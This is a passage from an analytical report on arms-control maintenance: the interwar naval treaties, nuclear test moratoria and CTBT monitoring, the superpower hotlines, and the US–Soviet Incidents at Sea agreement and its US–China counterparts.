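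The treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936 and continue after that until a power ended it. Any power could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. A power could call a conference if it thought its security had changed, and the United States had to convene one after eight years to consider new technology. The treaty set up no consultative commission to handle problems between conferences.

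### Counting ships without inspectors

Navies checked on each other through spies and newspapers. Capital ships were huge, took years to complete and were usually built in the open. In 1921 the British Admiralty expected to learn of any new battleship before long from some source, and French and American officials agreed that such ships were hard to hide. If one power had cheated, its rivals would therefore have had time to respond before the new ship was ready to fight. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the powers could limit battleships without facing the trade-off between transparency and security.

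The naval treaties made limited provision for cooperative monitoring, although they have been described as having none. Each government had to tell the others when it authorized, started and completed a replacement ship, and to report the ship's weight and dimensions. But nobody had a right to check those figures, so the reports were useful mainly for things that outsiders could see for themselves.

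Rival navies could count each other's ships more easily than they could tell how much each ship weighed. In 1932 the Admiralty accepted that a small excess in weight would go unnoticed, but thought that a large one would soon be discovered. Japan declared several cruisers at the treaty maximum of 10,000 tons, though they reportedly weighed about 3,000 tons more. The extra 30 percent could matter in a fight between two cruisers, but it gave Japan a much smaller advantage than a hidden squadron would have.

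### Armies and aircraft

The powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Conscription produced trained reserves who weren't counted in a peacetime army, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because they saw no way to verify the line between civilian and military production.

Inspection might have solved this. After 1919 the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament on the spot, and both British and French officials thought the supervision had worked. France insisted on similar inspections under any new agreement on land or air forces. Britain refused, and the cabinet papers that Coe and Vaynman quote show why. Some stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. Britain had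 also promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little the promise was worth. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

These papers are strong evidence that the trade-off shaped British policy, but weaker evidence that it alone prevented an agreement. France wanted to keep Germany militarily inferior, and Hall notes that Germany would join a new system only as an equal. Better inspections could not have settled that dispute, and the general disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 had failed by 1934.

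### The race moves to cruisers

The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a navy could build. At the end of the First World War, most cruisers had weighed 3,000 to 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. After the treaty, navies built cruisers up to the new limits, and people called them "Washington cruisers". Hall attributes their design almost entirely to the treaty. But Britain had started a 9,750-ton cruiser in 1917, so cruisers were already growing before the treaty gave every navy the same target.

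Cruisers were also harder to limit than battleships. A battle fleet mainly has to deter another battle fleet, so two fleets of similar size can make both countries feel safe. Cruisers attacked and defended merchant shipping, and a single raider could occupy many defenders. The number a country needed depended on its trade routes, coastline and bases, and Hall compares the question to asking how long a piece of string is. Britain had a scattered empire to patrol and was content with small cruisers. The United States had few overseas bases and argued for large, long-range cruisers. Talks in Geneva in 1927 failed, and relations between the two countries reached their lowest point of the period.

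By 1929 both were close to a race in cruisers. President Hoover and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, trusted each other enough to try again, and a conference in London produced a new treaty in April 1930. These are its tonnage limits, from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, with totals added:

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as share of US |
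|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The United States got more of the heavy cruisers it wanted and Britain more of the light ones. Japan got a higher ratio than the 60 percent it had accepted for capital ships.

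The negotiators also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, and Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to take nine more capital ships out of service. The Washington definition of an aircraft carrier had covered only ships above 10,000 tons, which left smaller carriers unrestricted, so the negotiators expanded it to cover carriers of any size.

France and Italy stayed outside the new tonnage limits. When France ratified the Washington treaty in 1923, it had declared that the battleship ratios could not apply to other types of ship, and it would not concede equality to Italy. The London treaty therefore had an escalator clause that let any of its three members exceed its limits if building by an outside power threatened it. The other two members could then expand in proportion. French submarine forces grew larger than Britain's, but Britain never used the clause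 because it feared upsetting the balance with the United States and Japan.

Competition shifted to the types of ship that the Washington treaty did not limit, but this did not cancel out the savings. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers spent less on large warships for over a decade. Britain and the United States also kept their cruisers, destroyers and submarines well below the London limits until about 1934.

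### Why the treaties ended

The London treaty openly split Japan's navy. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, used Japanese naval records and found that opposition to limits had been growing throughout the 1920s, especially on the Naval General Staff, while the leaders of the Navy Ministry defended the limits. The National Diet Library's *Diagram of the various factions* lists the prime minister and the navy minister as supporters of the new treaty and the chief of the naval general staff as an opponent. The government got the treaty ratified, but had to promise the navy more money.

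In 1931 the Japanese army began its conquest of Manchuria. At talks in London in late 1934, Japan demanded an end to the ratios, and on 29 December it gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. Its ambassador explained, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that Japan had wanted all the powers to give notice together, but none had agreed. Because Japan gave notice before the end of 1934, the treaty expired on the earliest date its terms allowed. Japan then walked out of a second London conference. Britain, France and the United States signed a treaty there in March 1936 that limited the size of ships but no longer their number. Hall thinks it forbade only what the signatories would not or could not have done anyway.

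One explanation for the collapse is that the terms had become outdated. Hall argues that the system was vulnerable because it did not cover every naval power or every kind of weapon. He also calls the 5:3 ratio "a disastrous mistake", because it offended Japan and isolated the Japanese leaders who defended it, without making Britain and the United States strong enough to fight in the western Pacific. Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties*, distinguishes arms control that also tries to settle political conflicts from arms control that deals only with weapons. The Washington conference limited weapons but also addressed some political conflicts. Britain and Japan gave up their alliance, and together with France and the United States they promised to hold a joint conference on any serious dispute over their Pacific islands. The later naval conferences were mostly about tonnage. Goldman's distinction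 suggests that governments maintained the naval limits but neglected the political settlement that had made them acceptable.

The other explanation is that Japan's aims changed so much that no revision could have satisfied it. Two days before the notice, Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that expansionists there wanted control of trade, and eventually political dominance, from China to the Dutch East Indies. He still expected Japan to compromise once the United States built up to its treaty limits, because the army and navy already took about 47 percent of Japan's budget. Japan chose an arms race instead, and its building programmes of 1931 and 1934 already included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the limits would end. Hall also gives weight to this explanation, since he thinks limits require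 governments that want them, and by 1935 most did not.

The second explanation fits the order of events better, because maintenance had not lapsed before the collapse. The powers had met repeatedly, and in 1930 they closed the worst technical gaps. By 1934 Japan wanted equality, which Britain and the United States would not accept because they had other oceans to guard, while Japan could concentrate its fleet in the western Pacific. Germany's rearmament was also making limits less attractive in Europe, so part of the system might have failed even without Japan.

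But the treaties had influenced Japanese politics. Asada's evidence shows that the navy already had opponents of limits before the 1930s, and Hall argues that resentment of the ratios strengthened the nationalists. Two admirals from the pro-treaty faction, Saito Makoto and Okada Keisuke, led Japan's governments from 1932 to early 1936. Japan gave notice of withdrawal under Okada, which suggests that the moderates had lost control of naval policy while still in office.

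The 1930 renegotiation gives some support to the view that maintenance can do harm, since it gave opponents of the limits a cause to rally around. But if the old terms had been left alone, the cruiser race would probably have gone ahead, and Japan could still have given notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

Hall also argues that after 1931 the treaties restrained Britain and the United States more than Japan. The tonnage limits are weak evidence for this, because both countries had chosen to stay below them for years. The ban on new Pacific fortifications is better evidence, although Congress might not have paid for strong bases in Guam and the Philippines even without the ban.

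## Limits on nuclear testing since 1958

A large nuclear explosion, like a battleship, is hard to hide from rivals abroad. States test warheads mainly to find out whether new designs work, so limiting tests slows weapons development without capping how many weapons a state may own. The nuclear powers have limited their testing in some way for most of the years since 1958, usually without letting inspectors in.

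### The first moratorium

By 1958, radioactive fallout from tests in the atmosphere had alarmed people in many countries. The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October, when they opened talks with the Soviet Union on a permanent ban. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped as well. The three countries had signed no agreement to stop, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the West did.

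The test-ban talks stalled over inspections. American physicists had calculated that a state could muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, and the United States wanted inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies. France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

In July 1961, as a crisis over Berlin grew, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that he would resume testing. The first explosion came on 1 September, a day or two after the public announcement. More than fifty followed before the end of the year, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States tested underground within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

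The moratorium collapsed even though the three governments' negotiators had met more than 300 times by then. Better detection would not have saved it, because the Soviet Union resumed testing openly. American planners had overlooked that a state that prepares in secret can gain several months on a rival that has let its test sites run down. President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted a treaty in 1963, they insisted on keeping the weapons laboratories strong and the country ready to resume testing, a kind of maintenance that each side could do alone.

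### Banning what each side could see

The 1963 treaty between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Each side could detect such tests with its own aircraft, satellites and listening posts. The negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections a year a ban on them would need. The Americans had lowered their demand to seven, and the Soviet Union offered two or three.

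After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, testing moved underground, much as naval competition had moved to cruisers after 1922. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. But the treaty nearly ended fallout, and it has lasted for over sixty years without a commission, an inspectorate or regular meetings. Even the two nuclear powers that refused to sign stopped testing in the atmosphere, France in 1974 and China in 1980. This is only weak evidence against the idea that restraint decays without deliberate maintenance, because a state that could test underground had little reason to cheat.

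In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve it for sixteen years. Michael Krepon recalls in *The return of nuclear testing?* (Arms Control Wonk) that it stalled there during the Reagan administration amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Both governments said they would observe the limit anyway.

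The argument was partly about geology. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion (the energy it releases) from its magnitude, and the relation between the two depends on the rock. If Y is the yield in kilotons, commonly used formulas are

magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀Y for Nevada, and

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀Y for the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan.

The rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic signal than the rock beneath the Soviet test site. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would register about magnitude 6.1, which would correspond to about 465 kilotons under the formula for Nevada tests. American analysts knew they had to correct for the difference but disagreed about how much, so the same recordings could look like compliance or a serious violation.

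### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1988 the two governments tried to settle the matter by measuring each other's tests directly in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists came to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and Americans went to Kazakhstan for one on 14 September. The visitors lowered a cable into the ground close to the device. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and electronics at the surface recorded how fast it shortened. Scientists could then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave, given the properties of the rock. Both sides could tolerate the method because it revealed little about the warhead.

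The two sides also exchanged seismic recordings of the explosions, so they could check their formulas for estimating yield from seismic magnitude against yields they had measured at the test sites. They then negotiated new inspection rules for the 1974 treaty, and the US Senate approved it 98 to 0 in 1990.

This is good evidence that joint maintenance can end a quarrel about compliance. It is less clear that the measurements changed minds. Many seismologists had already concluded that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit, and by 1988 relations were improving for other reasons. Earlier, in August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. Although a halt was easy to monitor, the United States declined, and he resumed testing eighteen months later.

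### A comprehensive ban that is not in force

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium that later presidents kept. Negotiations to ban all nuclear explosions began in Geneva in 1994. Adopting a treaty text there required consensus, and India refused to agree, so governments took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). France and China had finished their last series of tests earlier that year.

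The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. It kept its signature, continued to host monitoring stations and said it would not be the first to test. The treaty had 179 ratifications by September 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

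The US Senate had voted down the treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that small violations would go undetected and that the country might one day need to test. Neither that vote nor Russia's withdrawal led to a test. Since 1996, the only states to openly set off nuclear explosions have been India and Pakistan, which both tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

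### What the monitoring network can detect

The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has been building a worldwide network of stations since the 1990s.

| Type of station | Number planned | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves travelling through the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air and, at half the stations, radioactive gas |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound too low for people to hear, from explosions in the atmosphere |
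| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |

Sixteen laboratories bring the total to 337, of which 307 were running in February 2026.

Analysts in Vienna first have to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces more sideways shaking. Seismic waves can't show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, so analysts look for gases such as radioactive xenon, which hardly reacts with anything and can seep up through cracks in the rock.

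North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton. More than twenty seismic stations detected it, at about magnitude 4.1, although the monitoring network was far from complete. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up xenon, which analysts traced back to North Korea using weather records. North Korea's last test, in 2017, registered about magnitude 6.1, which means the ground motion was a hundred times larger than in 2006.

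Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, puts the smallest explosion the network can detect at roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3 percent of the Hiroshima explosion (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). A state could hide a somewhat larger test by decoupling it, the muffling method that American physicists worried about in 1959. A device hung in a large underground chamber sends a much weaker shock wave to distant sensors than one packed tightly into rock, according to NNSA (2026), the US agency that builds nuclear warheads. In a pair of American tests in a Mississippi salt dome in the 1960s, the chamber cut the signal by a factor of about 70. But a chamber for even one kiloton would have to be roughly 50 metres across, and the state would have to dig it without anyone noticing.

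The treaty allows on-site inspections in doubtful cases. Any member could request a search of up to 1,000 square kilometres, which would go ahead if 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council agreed. No inspections can take place until the treaty enters into force. The network therefore provides only monitoring, and governments handle verification by drawing their own conclusions from the data.

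### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

On 29 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order's meaning was unclear. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, conducts nuclear tests, and some people took the order to be about missiles (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Russia responded by threatening to resume testing too (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

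In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that "equal basis" referred to tests that Russia and China were already conducting in secret. He said Russia had carried out supercritical tests, in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself and grows. He also said China had prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had conducted one on 22 June 2020, using decoupling to hide it (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*).

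In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball said that the five long-established nuclear powers all understand the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to forbid any self-sustaining chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, which don't produce a self-sustaining reaction, are legal. Seismometers a continent away can't distinguish a subcritical experiment from a supercritical one with a yield equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT, so the treaty's monitoring network can neither support nor refute the charge that Russia has conducted supercritical tests.

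The charge against China concerns a larger explosion at a specific time. Floyd first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that day, and China's ambassador in Vienna cited him when denying the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Eleven days later Floyd (2026) added that the stations had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart near China's test site at Lop Nur, far too weak to establish their cause from that data alone. On the same day a second American official, Christopher Yeaw, said he had "virtually no doubt" that it was a test. His evidence was a tremor of magnitude 2.75 recorded at a station in Kazakhstan, about 750 kilometres away, according to bne IntelliNews's *US official confident China shook Kazakhstan with underground nuclear weapons test* (2026).

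The formula for the Soviet site implies that a device packed into hard rock would need a yield of only about 5 tonnes to produce a magnitude of 2.75. If a chamber had cut the signal by a factor of 70, the yield would have been nearly 400 tonnes, which fits DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". Both figures are rough, because the formula comes from much larger explosions and the factor of 70 from a different kind of rock. The accusation is therefore physically possible, but a small earthquake could also have produced that magnitude.

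Other evidence has not settled the question. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found satellite images of Lop Nur inconclusive, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. No other government had confirmed the claim when the Polish institute PISM reviewed it in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). Kimball said in October the accusations still lacked independent confirmation.

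At the start of December 2026 the moratorium was still holding, in the sense that nobody had openly resumed testing. Russia's foreign ministry said in September that it was still observing the moratorium and called Trump's order a direct threat to it, according to RT's *Захарова* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting decoupled tests. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) reported that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part in a practice inspection in Namibia in November.

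American and Chinese officials have also discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories. China raised the idea first, according to a CNN report summarised in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). An article on the Chinese news site Guancha, *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), adds that the talks were informal and also covered test sites. Visits timed to coincide with experiments could let each country check the other's very small tests, as the 1988 exchange did for large ones, but they would not establish what happened in 2020.

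### Why states have not gone back to testing

*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026) describes the treaty as a moment when the world "chose restraint". A less flattering account is that the nuclear powers stopped testing once they had learned what they needed. France and China finished their last tests before they signed, as one would expect of the shallow agreements that Downs and colleagues warned about.

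The United States gains from the moratorium even without a treaty. It carried out more than half of the roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions in history, while China carried out 45, so other countries would have more to learn if everyone resumed testing. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, found that specialists agreed American tests would prompt other countries to follow and give them a chance to catch up. Restraint is therefore close to self-enforcing for the United States. China has a stronger reason to test, because it is developing new warheads with far less test data. Its main reason to hold back is that an open test would free the United States, Russia and India to test as well.

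Testing can also damage a state's reputation and bring sanctions. India and Pakistan faced sanctions after their 1998 tests, and North Korea faced much harsher ones. But this deterrent depends on other governments' willingness to punish, and it is weaker for great powers than for small ones.

Laboratory programmes are harder to classify because they require constant deliberate work but no cooperation with a rival. Since the 1990s the United States has spent billions of dollars a year on computer simulation, giant lasers and subcritical experiments so that it can certify its old warheads without exploding any. Such programmes make restraint self-enforcing by reducing what a state would gain from a test. But they also keep the old test sites active, and in satellite images a tunnel for legal experiments looks much like a tunnel for illegal ones. In 2023 the head of the NNSA offered to work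 out a way for other countries to observe American subcritical experiments, which would have made a national programme part of a joint effort to maintain restraint.

The monitoring network is the clearest case of joint maintenance by rival states. It has avoided most of the trade-off between transparency and security, because seismometers reveal little about a country's military forces. Its effect on behaviour is hard to measure, since it has never been switched off. Legal support for the test ban did weaken when the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, but neither country resumed testing. Restraint has evidently not needed a treaty in force, though without one there is no agreed way to investigate Lop Nur.

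If the American accusations are true, the side that kept to the limits has gained no knowledge from such tests while its rivals have, as sceptics of arms control would predict. How much the rivals learned depends on the yields. An explosion equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT can help check that a warhead is safe, but it can't show that a new hydrogen bomb works. Tests of several hundred tonnes would be more useful. DiNanno quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that the political and military consequences of a violation are what count once it is discovered. By that standard, answering a small hidden test with an open one would leave the United States worse off, because it would give all the other nuclear powers a reason to run large tests, which they can't now hide from the monitoring network.

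## Hotlines and rules for encounters at sea

The treaties on battleships and nuclear tests restricted what states could build or test. Deconfliction is meant only to keep their forces from clashing by accident. It requires little of each side, so one might expect it to last without much work once they have agreed on a rule or installed a hotline.

Stein's theory of coordination supports that expectation for two ships that only want to avoid each other. But a warship's captain may also want to force a rival out of the way, for instance to break up an exercise. Two ships on converging courses are then playing the game of chicken, here with illustrative payoffs:

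| | B gives way | B holds course |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A holds course** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each captain wants to hold course if the other will give way, but if both hold course, they collide. A rule about who must give way solves the problem. If the rule requires ship A to give way, A prefers the small loss from turning to the much larger loss from a collision, and ship B has no reason to turn. The rule is self-enforcing as long as both sides accept that it applies. A state that thinks foreign ships have no right to be in an area may not accept the rule there, because it may want those ships to fear a collision.

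### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged urgent messages through diplomatic channels that sometimes took many hours. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), officials had proposed a direct link as early as 1958, without success. The United States proposed one in December 1962, the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August, ten months after the crisis.

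The Washington-Moscow hotline began as a pair of teleprinter links, not a red telephone. Written messages gave leaders time to think and translators time to get the words right. The main cable ran under the Atlantic and through Scandinavia, with a radio backup through Morocco. The two governments agreed to add satellite links in 1971 and fax machines in 1984, and in 2008 they moved the hotline to a computer network that carries email. Operators have kept it ready by exchanging test messages every hour, often passages from literature.

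Leaders have used the hotline mainly when their allies were at war. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967 they exchanged twenty messages. When Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate, which was close to the use the hotline's founders had in mind. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria, and Johnson ordered a fleet towards the Syrian coast. The danger passed partly because Israel had by then taken the ground it wanted.

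Henry Kissinger later wrote that he had used the hotline to keep up the pressure on Moscow during the India-Pakistan war of 1971. Jimmy Carter claimed that he used the hotline to send his toughest message as president, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Miller concludes that a hotline can calm a crisis or inflame it, depending on what leaders send. He still thinks it is worth having as insurance. Some analysts doubt that it would survive the early stages of a nuclear war, when leaders would need it to negotiate a ceasefire.

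States that have a hotline do not always use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the two countries had hotlines, but India did not use them to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the accident only two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate. The episode is evidence that rivals can get through an accident without talking, although the missile carried no warhead and hit nothing important.

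### Centres for routine messages

Leaders rarely use the hotline, but the nuclear risk reduction centres exchange messages every day. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed such centres in 1983. That autumn the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet warning system gave a false alarm of five American missiles, and a NATO exercise led Moscow to raise the readiness of some of its forces. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in September 1987 and opened the centres the following April, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry.

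The senators had wanted the centres to host discussions of nuclear doctrine and help to manage crises. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) explain in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that the centres instead took on the narrower role of providing a secure line for notifications that other agreements require. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching any long-range ballistic missile, including where it will take off and where it should land. The American centre handled 1,800 messages in its first year and 15,000 in 1997, by which time it was serving about 20 agreements and many more countries. Staff at the two ends test the line every two hours.

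It is hard to tell whether all this has prevented anything. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert and used the centre to tell Russia that the alert was not aimed at it. The message was sensible, but relations were good at the time, and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone with an offer of help. Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare this with a scare in January 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Norway had warned the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have reached them if it had gone to the Russian centre, which seems likely because the centre is inside the defence ministry.

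The war in Ukraine has been a better test of whether such arrangements last. In 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion, Russia sent the American centre 891 notifications under New START, the treaty that capped both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. That was more than in 2021. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending daily updates on nuclear forces, but it kept sending notices of missile launches and kept its centre staffed, Time reported that year. In November 2024 it gave notice before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. New START expired in February 2026, and Alberque and colleagues infer from the lack of complaints that both sides still observe the 1988 agreement.

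The two kinds of notice used the same line between the same two rivals, so bad relations alone cannot explain why one stopped and the other continued. Stein's theory predicts this difference. Russia could withhold data on its forces to pressure Washington over Ukraine, but withholding a launch notice would have endangered Russia itself, because the United States might have mistaken a test for an attack.

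More ambitious schemes have done worse. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a jointly staffed centre in Moscow, where officers would share data from both countries' early-warning systems. The centre never opened. The governments disagreed about tax and legal liability, and Russia later held back a related agreement on launch notices in protest at American missile defences in Europe.

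### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The Soviet navy began operating far from home in the 1960s. Its ships pushed into American formations, shouldered other vessels aside and shone lights at their bridges, and American crews used some of the same tactics. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past the aircraft carrier *Essex* off Norway.

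Alberque and colleagues present the *Essex* crash as the event that made the problem urgent. But the United States had proposed talks two months earlier, in March 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Incidents at Sea Agreements*. The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. So even a rule that would benefit both navies did not come about by itself. Formal talks began in October 1971, and the navies signed the agreement less than eight months later, at the Moscow summit on 25 May 1972.

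The agreement has these main rules:

- Ships must keep clear of the other side's formations and must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at its ships.
- Ships must not shine searchlights at the other side's bridges, and aircraft must approach its ships and planes with caution.
- Ships use an agreed set of signals to tell each other what they are about to do.
- Each side gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
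- The navies report incidents through their attachés in the two capitals and meet every year to review them.

In 1973 the two sides added a ban on mock attacks against civilian ships. They never agreed on how close was too close. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance, while the Americans preferred general rules of conduct. The U.S. Naval Institute described the question as still open 45 years after the signing. The agreement also left out submerged submarines, which depend on hiding, and American and Russian submarines were still colliding in the early 1990s.

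Within two years of the agreement, the number of incidents had fallen from about 100 a year to about 40, according to Pedrozo (2012), a former US Navy lawyer. This coincided with the warmest period of the Cold War, so the agreement may not have caused all of the fall. The early 1980s are a better test of the agreement because relations were bad again. In June 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, American officers raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He added that, after Soviet complaints, the Americans had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers. Lehman was building up the fleet to confront the Soviet navy, so he had little reason to exaggerate its cooperation.

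The reviews nearly stopped in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That April, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly violating the agreement near the *Harlan County*, a landing ship it had sent to watch an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked the Pentagon out of it. Cifrino argued that the review was the place to complain about violations, and that the Soviet Union could treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new agreement.

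The Americans went to Moscow but refused the usual lavish entertainment. Their Soviet hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Earlier Soviet delegations to the United States had toured New York, but the outings for the one that came to Washington in 1981 were to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store.

People often credit the agreement's durability to the fact that naval officers run it, and the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII* (2018) calls this one secret of its success. Professional sympathy probably helped, but it doesn't explain what happened in 1980, when the navy's own chief was considering postponing the review. The fixed date in the signed agreement also mattered, because somebody would have had to defend skipping the review.

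The agreement was less help when the two sides disagreed about the right to pass through territorial waters, because it covered only the seas beyond them. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were passing through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, where the United States claimed a right of innocent passage. The governments settled the dispute in 1989 with a joint statement on what the law allowed.

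After the Cold War the reviews became less regular. Alberque and colleagues report that the navies held no review in 1994, 2004 or 2014, and that the pandemic prevented one in 2020. The agreement survived these gaps because it renews itself every three years unless one side withdraws. The navies still met in June 2016, when Russian aircraft were flying dangerously close to American ships, and American officers objected at the review in Naples, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016). Close passes continued in the Baltic and the Black Sea.

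The navies met in Moscow in May 2021 (*U.S., Russian Navies Hold Annual Consultations*, 2021). It is unclear whether they have held a review since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, though neither side has withdrawn from the agreement. Within days of the invasion, the two militaries set up a separate line to keep their forces apart. In February 2026 they agreed to restore a channel between their top commanders that had been suspended since late 2021, according to gCaptain (2026). By then, American and Russian forces had avoided a direct clash through four years of war next to NATO's borders.

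### The United States and China

American and Chinese ships and aircraft also meet at close quarters, mostly near China. Since the 1990s the United States has sought an agreement with China like the 1972 one. China has refused, saying that this would imply hostility like that between the superpowers. In 1998 the two countries signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which requires regular meetings on safety but contains no rules of behaviour.

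On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. The 1998 agreement had not prevented the collision, and American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. The governments resolved the crisis through their embassies, with a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry".

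In 2014, Pacific navies, including China's, adopted a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea that borrowed many signals from the 1972 agreement. That November, the American and Chinese militaries agreed on rules of behaviour for their own encounters, which they extended to aircraft in 2015. None of these rules is binding. Alberque and colleagues write that China does not apply the code to its coast guard and rejects applying any of the rules in waters where it claims sovereignty, including much of the South China Sea. This dispute covers waters where many of the encounters occur, whereas the superpowers' dispute in 1988 concerned a narrow strip of coastal water.

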